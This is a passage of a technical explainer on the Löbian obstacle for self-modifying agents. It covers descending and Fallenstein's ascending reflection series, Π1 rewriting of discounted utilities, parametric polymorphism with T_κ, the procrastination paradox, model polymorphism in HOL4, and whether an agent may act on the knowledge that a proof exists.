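A higher starting point gives more rewrites, and we can start higher than any whole number by using the ordinals, which continue after 0, 1, 2 and the rest with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω × 2 and beyond. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ, and let T_{ω+1} add the reflection schema for T_ω.

An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any whole number n, since the schema for Tₙ is among its axioms. It can't approve one that uses T_ω itself, so it has to pick a particular n. If it picks a million, at most a million more successors can follow that one. An agent that starts from T_ω×2 could approve a successor that uses T_ω+1000. Later successors could count down to T_ω, pick a million there, and count down again. A larger ordinal lets the agent and its successors pick a new number more often.

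Every descending series of ordinals still ends, because any nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member and an infinite descending series would have none. So a larger starting ordinal lets the agent put off deciding how many rewrites there will be, but the number is always finite.

### What each step down loses

The successor may have a better proposer and a faster checker, but it can't prove everything its parent can. For example, T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent, and ZFC doesn't.

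We can build the same series on PA instead of ZFC to get an example from ordinary mathematics. A Goodstein sequence starts with any whole number. To get the next term, we write the number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. For the term after that, we write the result in powers of 3 and replace every 3 with a 4 before subtracting 1, and so on. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4, which is 2², continues with 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60. It climbs until its numbers have more than 121 million digits, and then it falls to 0.

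Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA can't prove this. But for each starting number, PA can prove that the sequence from that number reaches 0, and PA can also prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. The reflection schema for PA allows the step from "PA proves it for every number" to "it is true for every number". So PA with its reflection schema proves Goodstein's theorem, and if an agent that uses this theory hands over to one that uses PA, the successor can't prove the theorem.

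An agent might need such a theorem to show that a control program will finish its calculation whatever reading it receives. The parent could rely on a proof to install that program, but its successor could not use that proof.

### Why an endless series needs a trick

The agents would never run out of theories if the series went the other way, with T₀ approving T₁, T₁ approving T₂, and so on without end. They couldn't use a ring of theories instead. As Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, if T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and so on until the last theory proves T₀ consistent, then T₀ can chain these proofs together to prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem T₀ is inconsistent. This argument doesn't rule out an endless series.

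Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent. The obvious infinite series is U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, where each Uₙ is PA plus the axiom Con(Uₙ₊₁). This series fails for a different reason. Let X be the sentence "every theory in the series is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves X.
2. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it proves X too, and therefore proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. But Uₙ has the axiom that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Uₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so X is true.
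4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, it proves X.
5. The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct, and every theory in the series is inconsistent.

Step 4 relies on PA's proof that every theory in the series proves the next one consistent. So a series that works must have this property without PA being able to prove it.

### Fallenstein's axioms

Fallenstein's report, which describes work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, gives such a series. To keep it apart from the descending one, call its theories F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Each consists of PA and one more axiom:

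Fₙ = PA + [ψ(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁)],

where ψ(n) means that the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. The definition of each theory refers to the next, and the diagonal lemma makes it precise.

PA can check each n separately, so if ZFC is consistent, PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Each Fₙ therefore proves Con(Fₙ₊₁). But "for every n, ψ(n)" means that ZFC is consistent, and PA can't prove that. So PA can't prove that every theory in the series proves the next one consistent, and step 4 fails.

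The series never runs out because the index goes up. An agent that uses F₀ can hand over to one that uses F₁, which can hand over to one that uses F₂, and so on. The agent needs only a counter that records which theory comes next. Checking ψ(n) takes almost no computation, because any number the counter could reach is far too small to code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

### Why the theories are sound

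Fallenstein first argues in ZFC that if ZFC is inconsistent, then F₀ is consistent.

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in it. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can prove that by checking.
2. The extra axiom of Fₙ starts with "if ψ(n)", so it adds nothing, and Fₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
3. ψ(n − 1) is true, so Fₙ₋₁ amounts to PA + Con(PA). The theory before that amounts to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to F₀.
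4. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. So F₀ is consistent.

ZFC therefore proves that if F₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If F₀ were in fact inconsistent, a computation would show this, so ZFC would prove it and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, F₀ is too.

The consistency of the other theories follows one by one. If Fₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Fₙ could prove this from the explicit derivation of a contradiction. Since Fₙ also proves Con(Fₙ₊₁), it would be inconsistent as well. So every theory in the series is consistent, and each extra axiom, "if ψ(n), then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent", is true. PA's axioms are true too, so the theories are sound.

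Assuming that ZFC is consistent is weaker than assuming an inaccessible cardinal, which the descending series needs. Fallenstein notes that we can weaken the assumption further by replacing ZFC with F₀ in the definition of ψ. If F₀ were inconsistent, it would then be equivalent to a theory built from PA by adding consistency statements finitely many times. Anyone who believes that all such theories are consistent can therefore conclude that F₀ is consistent.

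The theories still get weaker along the series, since Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent and Fₙ₊₁ can't. But they never fall below PA, and the loss is milder than in the descending series. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly indicates the length of the well-ordered processes that the theory can prove will end. Along Fallenstein's series this ordinal can only stay the same or fall, and since ordinals can't fall forever, it is eventually constant. Unlike in the descending series, an agent that uses F₀ has no proof of Goodstein's theorem to lose. None of the theories Fₙ proves it, because true axioms of the form that Fallenstein adds don't help PA prove that more processes end.

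### Why consistency is enough for some statements

Fₙ proves only that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, but the reflection premise requires that what Fₙ₊₁ proves is true. If Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every m, P(m)", where a computation can settle each P(m). An example is "at every hour m, the water is below the top of the dam", if we can compute the water level at any hour.

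Suppose T′ contains PA and proves a Π1 sentence that is false.

1. Since the sentence is false, there is a particular m for which P(m) is false.
2. A computation shows that P(m) is false. PA can reproduce any such computation as a proof, so PA proves that P(m) is false.
3. T′ contains PA, so T′ proves this too. But T′ also proves "for every m, P(m)", and so it proves P(m).
4. T′ is inconsistent.

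So if T′ is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true. PA can carry out the argument itself. Fₙ contains PA and proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, so for every Π1 formula φ it proves

for every k: if Fₙ₊₁ proves φ(k), then φ(k).

This is the reflection schema restricted to Π1 formulas. It covers Fallenstein's example goal, "do not destroy the world", if a computation can check, for any given time, whether the world has been destroyed by then.

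The argument fails for sentences that begin with "there is". For example, PA with the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent is itself consistent, because otherwise PA could prove its own consistency. But this theory proves the false sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". No single computation refutes that sentence, because each one rules out only one number and infinitely many remain.

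The restriction also avoids a problem in the series that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built, which puts the same condition ψ(n) in front of the full reflection schema and whose theories all prove that ZFC is inconsistent. Let S be the false sentence "there is a number that codes a contradiction in ZFC", and suppose PA proves that every theory in their series proves S. Then the nth theory proves that the next one proves S. The nth theory can therefore prove S, because the schema gives S if ψ(n) holds, and n codes a contradiction in ZFC if ψ(n) fails. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem every theory in the series does prove S. The proof applies reflection to S, which is not a Π1 sentence, so Fallenstein's theories don't allow that step.

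### Turning the target theorem into a Π1 sentence

The agent's target theorem compares two expected utilities, which can be any numbers that set theory can define, so in general it isn't a Π1 sentence. Fallenstein and Soares therefore change how the agent adds up utility. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it takes action a after observing o. Give each step a weight, say 1/2 for the present step, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the one after, and 1/2^(t+1) for step t. The new target theorem is

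½ EU(o, a, 0) + ¼ EU(o, a, 1) + ⅛ EU(o, a, 2) + … ≥ ½ EU(o, π_fb(o), 0) + ¼ EU(o, π_fb(o), 1) + ⅛ EU(o, π_fb(o), 2) + …

Call the left side A and the right side B. Both are infinite sums, so we can't simply calculate them and compare. But we can bound them. Suppose we add up the terms of A as far as step m. The weights that remain add up to 1/2^(m+1), and no step is worth more than 1, so A is at most the partial sum plus 1/2^(m+1). And since no utility is negative, B is at least the sum of its terms as far as any step n. The rewritten target theorem is

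for every m and n: (the terms of A up to step m) + 1/2^(m+1) ≥ (the terms of B up to step n).

If A ≥ B, then the left side of the rewritten theorem is at least A and the right side is at most B, so the theorem holds for every m and n. Conversely, suppose the theorem holds for every m and n. The left side approaches A as m grows, because 1/2^(m+1) shrinks towards 0, and the right side approaches B as n grows. So A ≥ B.

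For particular m and n, the rewritten theorem compares two finite sums. If the utilities are fractions that a program can compute, the program can also compute the sums and compare them. The pair m, n can be coded as one number, so the target theorem is then a Π1 sentence.

Suppose the reservoir agent's fallback is worth 0.5 at every step, and a proposed action is worth only 0.4 at every step. The target theorem for the action is false, and a short calculation reveals it:

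| Steps counted | The most the action can be worth | The least the fallback can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.469 |

After four steps, the action can't catch up with the fallback even if every later step is worth 1. A successor's theory, if consistent, can't prove that the action is as good as the fallback, because this arithmetic would contradict the proof. If the action were also worth 0.5 at every step, no number of rows would confirm that the two are equal, and the agent would need a general proof.

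The parent, which uses Fₙ, can now license a successor whose checker uses Fₙ₊₁. By the code lemma, the successor either falls back or has a proof in Fₙ₊₁ that its action is at least as good. That claim is a Π1 sentence, so the parent can conclude in Fₙ that it is true, and the rest of the argument is much the same as before. Fallenstein and Soares state that this gives a result analogous to their original derivation, though they don't write out all the details.

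Halving the weights at each step also keeps parent and successor in agreement. The successor gives its own first step a weight of 1/2, while the parent gives that step 1/4, and the same factor of two holds for every later step. The successor's totals are therefore twice the parent's totals for the same steps, so both rank any two options the same way. If the weights did not fall by the same ratio at each step, the successor could prove that an action was better by its own weights when it was worse by the parent's.

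The trick depends on the ≥ in the target theorem. To prove that A is strictly greater than B, it's enough to find one step after which B can't catch up, so "A > B" has the form "there is an m". Fₙ therefore can't rely on Fₙ₊₁'s proofs of Schmidhuber's strict target theorem, which requires a rewrite to be better than waiting.

### Is the construction too artificial?

The extra axioms are about proofs in ZFC and have nothing to do with reservoirs. Łełyk and Walsh write that endless series of this kind generally involve self-reference or other "ad hoc tricks", and that building one from natural theories isn't easy and may not be possible. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, call it well known that the natural theories are well-ordered by consistency strength, which means that any series of them that descends in strength must end. "Natural" has no exact definition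 here, but it covers theories such as PA and ZFC that mathematicians have studied for their own sake.

It isn't clear that this counts against the series. The agent needs axioms that are true and that a machine can recognise, and Fallenstein's are both. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a two-part theorem that answered a question of Gaifman's. The first part is that a program can list an endless series of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. The second is that, for any such series, PA can't prove in one general statement that each theory proves the next consistent, so some trick of this sort is unavoidable.

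A more practical worry is that the agents must not know something their designers believe. Suppose someone decides that ZFC is obviously consistent and adds Con(ZFC) to every theory in the series. The enlarged base theory can prove ψ(n) for every n at once. It can then prove that each theory proves the next consistent, so the argument about X goes through and every theory in the series becomes inconsistent. The designers can avoid this by replacing ZFC in the definition of ψ with something stronger, such as ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, but then nobody can safely add the consistency of that stronger theory to the whole series either. The designers have to set an upper limit in advance on what the whole line of agents will take as axioms.

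An agent that uses F₀ can approve a successor that uses F₁ but not one that uses F₀, so the weaker theory is more useful for the successor. Another objection is that F₀ proves everything the later theories prove, so an agent might as well just keep F₀. But the same reasoning would count against using any sound theory, since adding the statement that it is consistent always gives a stronger one.

The order of the theories causes trouble when agents have to trust each other at the same time. Suppose the reservoir agent uses F₃ and installs a controller that uses F₄ at the downstream dam. If the reservoir agent breaks down, the dam controller can't use the general argument to approve a replacement that uses F₃, because that would complete a ring, but it can approve one that uses F₅. Two controllers that both use F₄ also can't approve copies of each other.

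### Which goals are covered

The series covers goals that are Π1 sentences, such as never letting the water over the dam, and discounted sums of computable utilities. It doesn't cover goals such as the valley getting a water supply at some point, or utilities that no program can compute.

Other constructions go somewhat further. A theory is Σ1-sound if every claim it proves of the form "there is an m such that P(m)", with P(m) computable, is true. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), there is a series that a program can list in which every theory is Σ1-sound and proves that the next one is too. Łełyk and Walsh explain that Σ1-soundness also guarantees the truth of statements that the theory proves of the form "for every k there is an m", such as "after every drought, the reservoir eventually fills up again".

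The next kind of statement has the form "there is a k such that for every m", for instance "from some day on, the valley never floods again". A theory is Σ2-sound if every statement of this form that it proves is true. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless series of Σ2-sound theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ2-sound. So a line of agents that relies on such a series to trust its successors can't extend that trust to goals of this form.

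### The button again

The descending series allows only finite delay. Suppose the fallback is to press the button. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that waiting is fine if its successor uses T₆, because that successor will either press the button or have a proof in T₆ that the button will get pressed. The T₆ agent can wait for the same reason. After seven waits, the agent uses T₀ and can't use the argument again, so it presses. An agent that starts with T_ω can wait much longer, but it has to choose the number of steps before the countdown begins.

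Fallenstein's series has no last theory to force an agent to press the button, but the agent can't use the argument for waiting. That argument relies on the sentence "someone presses the button at some step", which is existential, and Fₙ can't infer that an existential sentence is true from the fact that Fₙ₊₁ proves it. So the agent presses by default. More generally, soundness rules out endless waiting in both series. If every agent waited forever, the first agent's checker would have accepted a proof that waiting was at least as good as pressing, which is false, so a sound theory can't prove it.

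With discounted utilities, a goal can't give a button press the same value whenever it happens. Suppose a press should always add 0.01 to the total, and no step can be worth more than 1 before discounting. At step 5 the weight is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a press can still add 0.01. At step 6 the weight is 1/128, or about 0.008, so a press can't add enough then or at any later step.

The Σ1-sound series is a harder test because its theories let each agent rely on its successor's proof that someone will press. Suppose every proposer has a time limit, so that a computation settles whether the agent at any given step presses. Each theory can then prove that waiting is fine. But "someone presses" is now a Σ1 claim, which a Σ1-sound theory proves only if it is true, so some agent must press. That agent's proposer must have run out of time before finding the proof that would have let the agent wait.

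## Can one theory approve copies of itself by leaving a number unspecified?

With a series of theories, an agent has to change its axioms even to keep the same program for another hour. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also contains a construction by Benja Fallenstein in which an agent and all its successors use a single theory. The construction is called parametric polymorphism, a programming term for code that works on any type of data without knowing which type it has.

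Start with a theory whose axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, such as PA. Add a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) that stands for a whole number, but no axiom that gives its value. Call the result T_κ. For every formula φ(κ, n), which may mention κ and one other number n, T_κ also has the axiom

if κ > 0, then for every n: □φ(κ, n) → φ(κ − 1, n).

Here □ refers to proofs in T_κ itself, which the diagonal lemma makes possible. If T_κ proves that the water behind the dam will stay below the top for κ hours, and κ is at least 1, we can conclude in T_κ that it will stay below the top for κ − 1 hours. So the axiom is the reflection schema with the added condition κ > 0 and a conclusion about κ − 1 instead of κ.

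### How the axiom escapes Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem turns a proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ. When φ doesn't mention κ, the new axiom gives only

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ),

and T_κ can't prove κ > 0, because all its axioms are true when κ is 0. If φ is 0 = 1, for example, T_κ proves that it is consistent if κ > 0, but it can't remove the "if".

The step from κ to κ − 1 is necessary too. Suppose the axiom ended in φ(κ, n) instead, and let φ be "κ = 0".

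1. If κ > 0, the altered axiom gives □(κ = 0) → κ = 0.
2. If κ = 0, the same implication is true because its second half is true.
3. So T_κ proves □(κ = 0) → κ = 0 in either case, and by Löb's theorem it proves κ = 0.

All the new axioms begin with "if κ > 0", so they would become useless if T_κ proved κ = 0. With the real axiom, step 1 gives only □(κ = 0) → κ − 1 = 0. T_κ can therefore prove that if it proves κ = 0, then κ is 0 or 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to that statement.

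The same reasoning shows that T_κ contains something like the descending series. If κ > 1, then T_κ doesn't prove κ = 0, so T_κ + (κ > 1) proves that T_κ + (κ > 0) is consistent. Similarly, T_κ + (κ > 2) proves that T_κ + (κ > 1) is consistent, and so on. But T_κ doesn't specify where the series starts.

### Why everything T_κ proves is true

We can show that T_κ is sound by induction on the value of κ.

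1. Let κ be 0. PA's axioms are true, and so are the new ones, because each begins with "if κ > 0".
2. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is some number k. Valid proofs lead from truths to truths, so every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is k.
3. Let κ be k + 1. Take one of the new axioms, and suppose T_κ does prove φ(κ, n). By step 2, φ(k, n) is true. But κ − 1 is now k, so the axiom's conclusion, φ(κ − 1, n), is the same statement as φ(k, n). The axiom is therefore true.
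4. So the axioms, and everything that follows from them, are true for every whole number κ.

The argument uses the fact that whether a proof exists doesn't depend on the value of κ, which is only a symbol in the proof. The argument assumes only that PA's axioms are true. If we start from ZFC instead, we need a set like the one used to show that the descending series is consistent.

Step 4 also makes a theorem about κ useful. If T_κ proves that the water will stay below the top for κ hours, then it will stay below the top for any number of hours, so it will never go over.

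### Two generations with the same axioms

Let G(t, k) mean that the water stays below the top during the k hours that start at hour t. The reservoir agent at hour 0 is A₀. It departs from its fallback only if it has a proof in T_κ that its action leads to G(0, κ). It considers opening the gate a quarter and installing A₁, which has a better proposer and the same checker. A₁ will depart from its own fallback only with a proof in T_κ that its action leads to G(1, κ). Suppose that T_κ proves three things:

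- opening the gate a quarter keeps the water below the top during hour 0;
- if A₁ takes its fallback action, the water stays below the top from hour 1 onwards;
- A₁ either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T_κ that its action leads to G(1, κ).

The third is the code lemma. A₀ can then reason as follows in T_κ.

1. If κ = 0, then G(0, κ) concerns no hours at all and is true.
2. If κ > 0 and A₁ takes its fallback action, the water stays below the top from hour 1 onwards, so G(1, κ − 1) is true.
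3. If κ > 0 and A₁ acts on a proof, the new axiom gives G(1, κ − 1).
4. G(1, κ − 1) covers hours 1 to κ − 1, and the present action takes care of hour 0. Together they cover the κ hours from hour 0, which is G(0, κ).

This is the theorem A₀ needs, so it may install A₁. At hour 1, A₁ considers a successor, A₂, which also uses T_κ. A₁ needs a proof of G(1, κ), and it gets one by repeating the four steps with every hour shifted one later. Like A₀, it has to prove safety for κ hours, and it has the same axioms. The successor's proof always covers one hour more than its parent has to rely on, as the table shows for κ = 3.

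| Agent | Hours its own proof covers | Hours it needs from its successor's proof |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| A₁ | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A₂ | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

So the hour between parent and successor makes up for the 1 that the axiom subtracts. The argument also works if A₁ is A₀'s own program an hour later.

### What the agent must not know

The agent can't use the number 3 in this way, because T_κ contains no information about κ. The theory has to leave κ unspecified. If the designers added κ > 0 to the axioms and let □ refer to the enlarged theory, the theory would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. If they kept □ referring to the old theory, the agent could no longer approve copies of itself.

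In the discussion under Squark's LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Soares explains that, as far as the agent can prove, its successors' theory might be inconsistent after the κth step. This doesn't matter for the agent's goal, which covers only κ steps.

The agent only has to prove that its actions are safe for κ hours, but it still behaves carefully because it can't prove any upper limit on κ. Suppose an action would weaken the dam so that it failed after 1,000 hours. T_κ can't prove that κ is at most 1,000, so it can't prove that the action is safe for κ hours, and the checker blocks it. The agent therefore has to find actions that are safe indefinitely.

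Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used T_κ to show that an agent can approve successors of equal strength in at least one consistent theory. They didn't offer T_κ as a realistic theory for an agent, and it is still hard to say what κ would mean to a rational agent or why such an agent would hold its axioms.

### Restating goals in terms of κ

Goals such as "the water never goes over the dam" are easy to restate because they break up into separate time steps, but utilities take more care. Suppose the reservoir agent's fallback is worth 0.5 at every step, while dredging the reservoir is worth 0.4 at the first step and 0.7 at every later one. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, dredging is worth 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55 in total, and the fallback is worth 0.5. If the agent counted only the first κ steps, it could never approve the dredging, because κ might be 1, and then dredging would be worth 0.2 and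 the fallback 0.25. Squark objected that an agent that knows nothing about κ can't prove useful bounds on a utility that depends only on a period of κ steps.

We can avoid this by adapting the Π1 form of the target theorem that Fallenstein's series uses. After κ steps, the remaining weights add up to 1/2^κ, which is the most the action can still gain. So the agent should prove

for every n: (the action's first κ terms) + 1/2^κ ≥ (the fallback's first n terms).

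For dredging, the left side is 0.7 if κ is 1 and 0.625 if κ is 2, and it falls toward 0.55 as κ grows, so it is always more than 0.5. Multiplying the successor's inequality for κ − 1 steps by a half and adding the present step's value gives the parent's inequality for κ steps. The agent can therefore use the license for discounted utilities as well as for safety.

This method doesn't work for goals of the form "at some point, X happens". In the button example, let E be the sentence "someone presses the button at some step". If the agent waits, its successor either presses or has a proof of E in T_κ. From this the agent can derive κ > 0 → E but not E itself, so it can't justify waiting and falls back to pressing. Using κ as the deadline doesn't let it wait either, since it would have to prove that the button gets pressed in time whatever κ is, including when the deadline is now.

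T_κ therefore avoids the procrastination paradox, but its agents can't sensibly put off even a harmless task without first setting a deadline. Soares mentions an unpolished version by Fallenstein that uses ordinals and allows goals such as doing something eventually, with time to decide on a deadline. He adds that some goals remain hard to express, for reasons similar to the procrastination paradox.

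### Asking an oracle about κ

Squark looked for a version in which goals needn't mention κ. He wanted it for a measure of a program's intelligence, based on what one can prove about the program in a fixed formal system. A program that looks for proofs in the same system might get a poor rating because of the Löbian obstacle. Squark calls the measure "updateless", after a decision theory in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance.

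In this variant the agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than a given number. The agent may act if it has a proof in T_κ that "if κ > n, this action achieves the goal", and the oracle has confirmed that κ > n. The real oracle answers yes for every n, but T_κ describes an oracle that answers truthfully about some particular whole number. The successor uses the same axioms but takes its oracle to be answering about κ + 1, which again compensates for the 1 that the axiom subtracts.

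According to T_κ, the first agent needs the oracle to confirm κ > 0, the second κ > 1, the third κ > 2, and so on. For any whole number κ, the oracle eventually answers no, and the agent that asked takes its fallback action. In the button example, that agent presses the button, so each agent can prove that waiting is fine. But the real oracle never answers no, so all the agents wait forever. T_κ's theorems are true of every chain whose oracle answers truthfully about a whole number, which the real oracle doesn't do.

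Squark accepted that the variant is open to the paradox, and suggested restricting it to goals where any failure shows up after finitely many steps, such as never letting the water over the dam. For utilities, the matching condition is roughly that a history can't have much lower utility than other histories that agree with it for a very long time. The goal of getting the button pressed at some time fails this condition. A history in which nobody ever presses it has zero utility, yet agrees for a million steps with one in which somebody presses it at the next step.

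Soares also doubted that a parent could trust its successor's oracle to be accurate. Squark replied that this isn't a problem if the successor is new software on the same hardware with the same oracle. Checking a new oracle is harder, and Squark didn't claim to have fully solved that. So the reservoir agent could rewrite its own program but would have weaker grounds for approving a controller at the downstream dam that has its own oracle.

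The agents in this variant, like those in a related system by the mathematician Nik Weaver, wrongly expect their chain to end. Squark therefore tried letting κ stand for an ordinal. An agent that could confirm κ ≥ ω would know that the chain is infinite. If it could confirm κ ≥ ω + 1, it would also know that the next agent will know this, and with κ ≥ ω × 2 it would know that all later agents will. The proof fails because cancelling the successor's "κ + 1" requires an ordinal immediately before κ, and ω has none. Squark left the post up with a note about the error, mainly for the discussion.

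### Proving a reflection principle in HOL4

T_κ has its version of reflection as an axiom, which we justify from outside the theory. Another technique, model polymorphism, proves a similar principle from an assumption about very large infinities. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, carried it out in HOL4. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that researchers had done little hands-on work of this kind, and that Fallenstein worried that theory alone might mislead them about where the engineering difficulties lie.

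Fallenstein and Kumar first proved a principle for a single step. They distinguish outer HOL, the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems, from inner HOL, a description of the same logic as data inside outer HOL. Kumar and colleagues had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. But a model can interpret the symbols of inner HOL in any way that satisfies its axioms, so this doesn't imply that the corresponding sentence of outer HOL is true. That requires a model in which the inner symbols mean what the outer ones mean.

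HOL sorts objects into types, such as truth values and numbers. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a very large type, µ, whose elements can serve as a universe of sets, and use a function that gives every outer object a copy in µ. Their program works through a sentence from its smallest parts upwards. For "the successor of x", it takes the copy of the successor function and the copy of x, and proves that the value of the inner expression is the copy of x + 1. For a whole sentence, it proves that the inner version is true in the model exactly when the outer version is true. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and therefore true. The program is about 1,800 lines long, supported by about 1,000 more lines of proof scripts.

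The result holds if µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's type of individuals. The sentence must not mention µ, because µ would then have to be smaller than itself.

According to MIRI, the most important difficulty that hadn't shown up in theory came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol serve many types. For example, "list" covers both lists of numbers and lists of truth values. The model has to interpret every instance that a sentence uses and keep the instances apart, so Fallenstein and Kumar label each copy in µ with its type.

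### Counting large cardinals

An agent can't use this principle repeatedly. Outer HOL needs an inaccessible cardinal to show that inner HOL's theorems are true, but the proofs in inner HOL can't assume one. If they assume one, outer HOL needs two, one larger than the other. If the number of cardinals is stated explicitly, it must fall with each use of the principle, which is another countdown. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an earlier example, a reflection rule for the theorem prover Nuprl in which every use has a level and may rely only on uses at lower levels.

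Model polymorphism turns the number into a variable. Let LCA(t) mean that µ contains t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. More exactly, LCA(0) says that µ is at least as large as the type of individuals. LCA(t + 1) says that µ is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller collection that satisfies LCA(t). Fallenstein and Kumar's principle is that, for every v,

if HOL proves "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

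Safe can be any relation between two numbers that HOL can define without type variables. The example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions that replace it, behave safely for t updates. The original version, v₀, installs v only if it has a proof in HOL that for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v). To verify v₀, its designers argue by cases.

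1. For t = 0, they verify v₀'s ordinary behaviour directly and leave out the replacement mechanism.
2. For t + 1, they assume LCA(t + 1). Then v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it would accept is safe for t updates.
3. It accepts v only with the required proof, and the principle then gives Safe(t, v).
4. So for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀).

Line 4 is what v₀ requires of any new version, so v₀ meets its own standard. A new version with the same kind of replacement mechanism can meet it by the same argument, and can also rewrite the proof checker. Each use of the principle requires one extra cardinal, which corresponds to the update just completed, as the hour did for the reservoir agent. The proof may build a different model of inner HOL for each t, which is roughly where the name comes from.

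To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, we have to assume LCA(t) for every t. If it held only up to t = 5, the theorem would guarantee only five safe updates. Fallenstein and Kumar note that if there is a Mahlo cardinal, ZFC provides a model of HOL in which LCA(t) holds for every t. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal so large that, among other things, the number of inaccessible cardinals below it equals the cardinal itself. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, but assuming that one exists is far stronger than assuming that PA's axioms are true, which is all that T_κ needs.

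Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the program that proves these principles, including the one with LCA, and a proof that a strongly inaccessible µ provides the universe of sets. The self-replacing operating system is only an illustration, and Safe is a placeholder in their theorem. They did not build an actual self-modifying system or a version of HOL that could replace its own checker, and left both to future work. Milawa accepts a new checker only with a proof that it proves nothing new, whereas this version of HOL could require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. MIRI announced that Fallenstein and Kumar would next use a grant from the Future of Life Institute to build toy agents in HOL that reason with model polymorphism.

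## May the agent act on the knowledge that a proof exists?

Suppose the reservoir agent builds a helper that can't act but searches for proofs in T, the agent's own theory, and reports what it finds. The helper reports a proof of A, the target theorem for opening the gate a quarter. The agent has verified the helper's program, so it can prove □A. But it may act only on a proof of A, and by Löb's theorem it can't get from □A to A without proving A some other way. The post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a similar case, in which an agent comes across a theorem prover that uses the agent's own axioms and is displaying a useful lemma.

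### Rechecking the proof

If the helper hands over its proof, the agent can run its own checker on it and act as usual. This requires no more trust in T than any other action does. Amin proposes a similar requirement for self-modifying programs, that every modification carry a proof.

An agent that can't act on the knowledge that a proof exists has to spend time checking the proof itself. *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, an interview published by Muehlhauser (2014), gives an example from Weaver, a mathematician. In his example, he wants to build a spaceship and has to be sure that it won't blow up. The proof is tedious, so he writes a program to fill in the details, and the program reports success. He has proved that the program works, so he knows that a line-by-line check would succeed, but he still has to do it. A parent that rechecked everything in the old format would also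 lose the kind of speed that Milawa gained from its new checkers.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to check. Let N be 10¹⁰⁰. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A that means "A has no proof in T with fewer than N symbols".

1. If A is true, a finite search through the shorter proofs confirms it. T can reproduce that search as a proof, so T proves A.
2. If A is false, then A has a short proof, so T proves A.
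3. T can carry out this argument itself, and therefore proves □A.

If T is consistent, A has no proof with fewer than N symbols, because such a proof would make A false, and T could then refute A by computation. So the agent can easily prove that a proof of A exists, but it could never write one out.

A parent could also recheck each proof before the successor acts, and block any action whose proof fails. The successor then can't act faster than the parent can check. The parent also has to keep working, so a controller at the downstream dam would be stuck whenever the reservoir agent broke down. If the successor built further agents, the parent would have to check their proofs too.

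### Accepting "A is provable" in place of A

The designers could instead change the agent's rule so that whenever a proof of A allows an action, a proof of □A allows it too. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the rule belongs to the agent's program and adds nothing to T. If T is sound and proves □A, then a proof of A exists, so A is true.

The new rule requires more of T than the old one does. PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent is a consistent theory, and it proves that every sentence has a proof. An agent using this theory could therefore do anything under the new rule, while under the old rule it would still be safe as long as its target theorems were Π1 sentences, since a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentences.

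If T is sound, the rule covers the helper's report and the proof too long to write out, but not two cases that Weaver describes.

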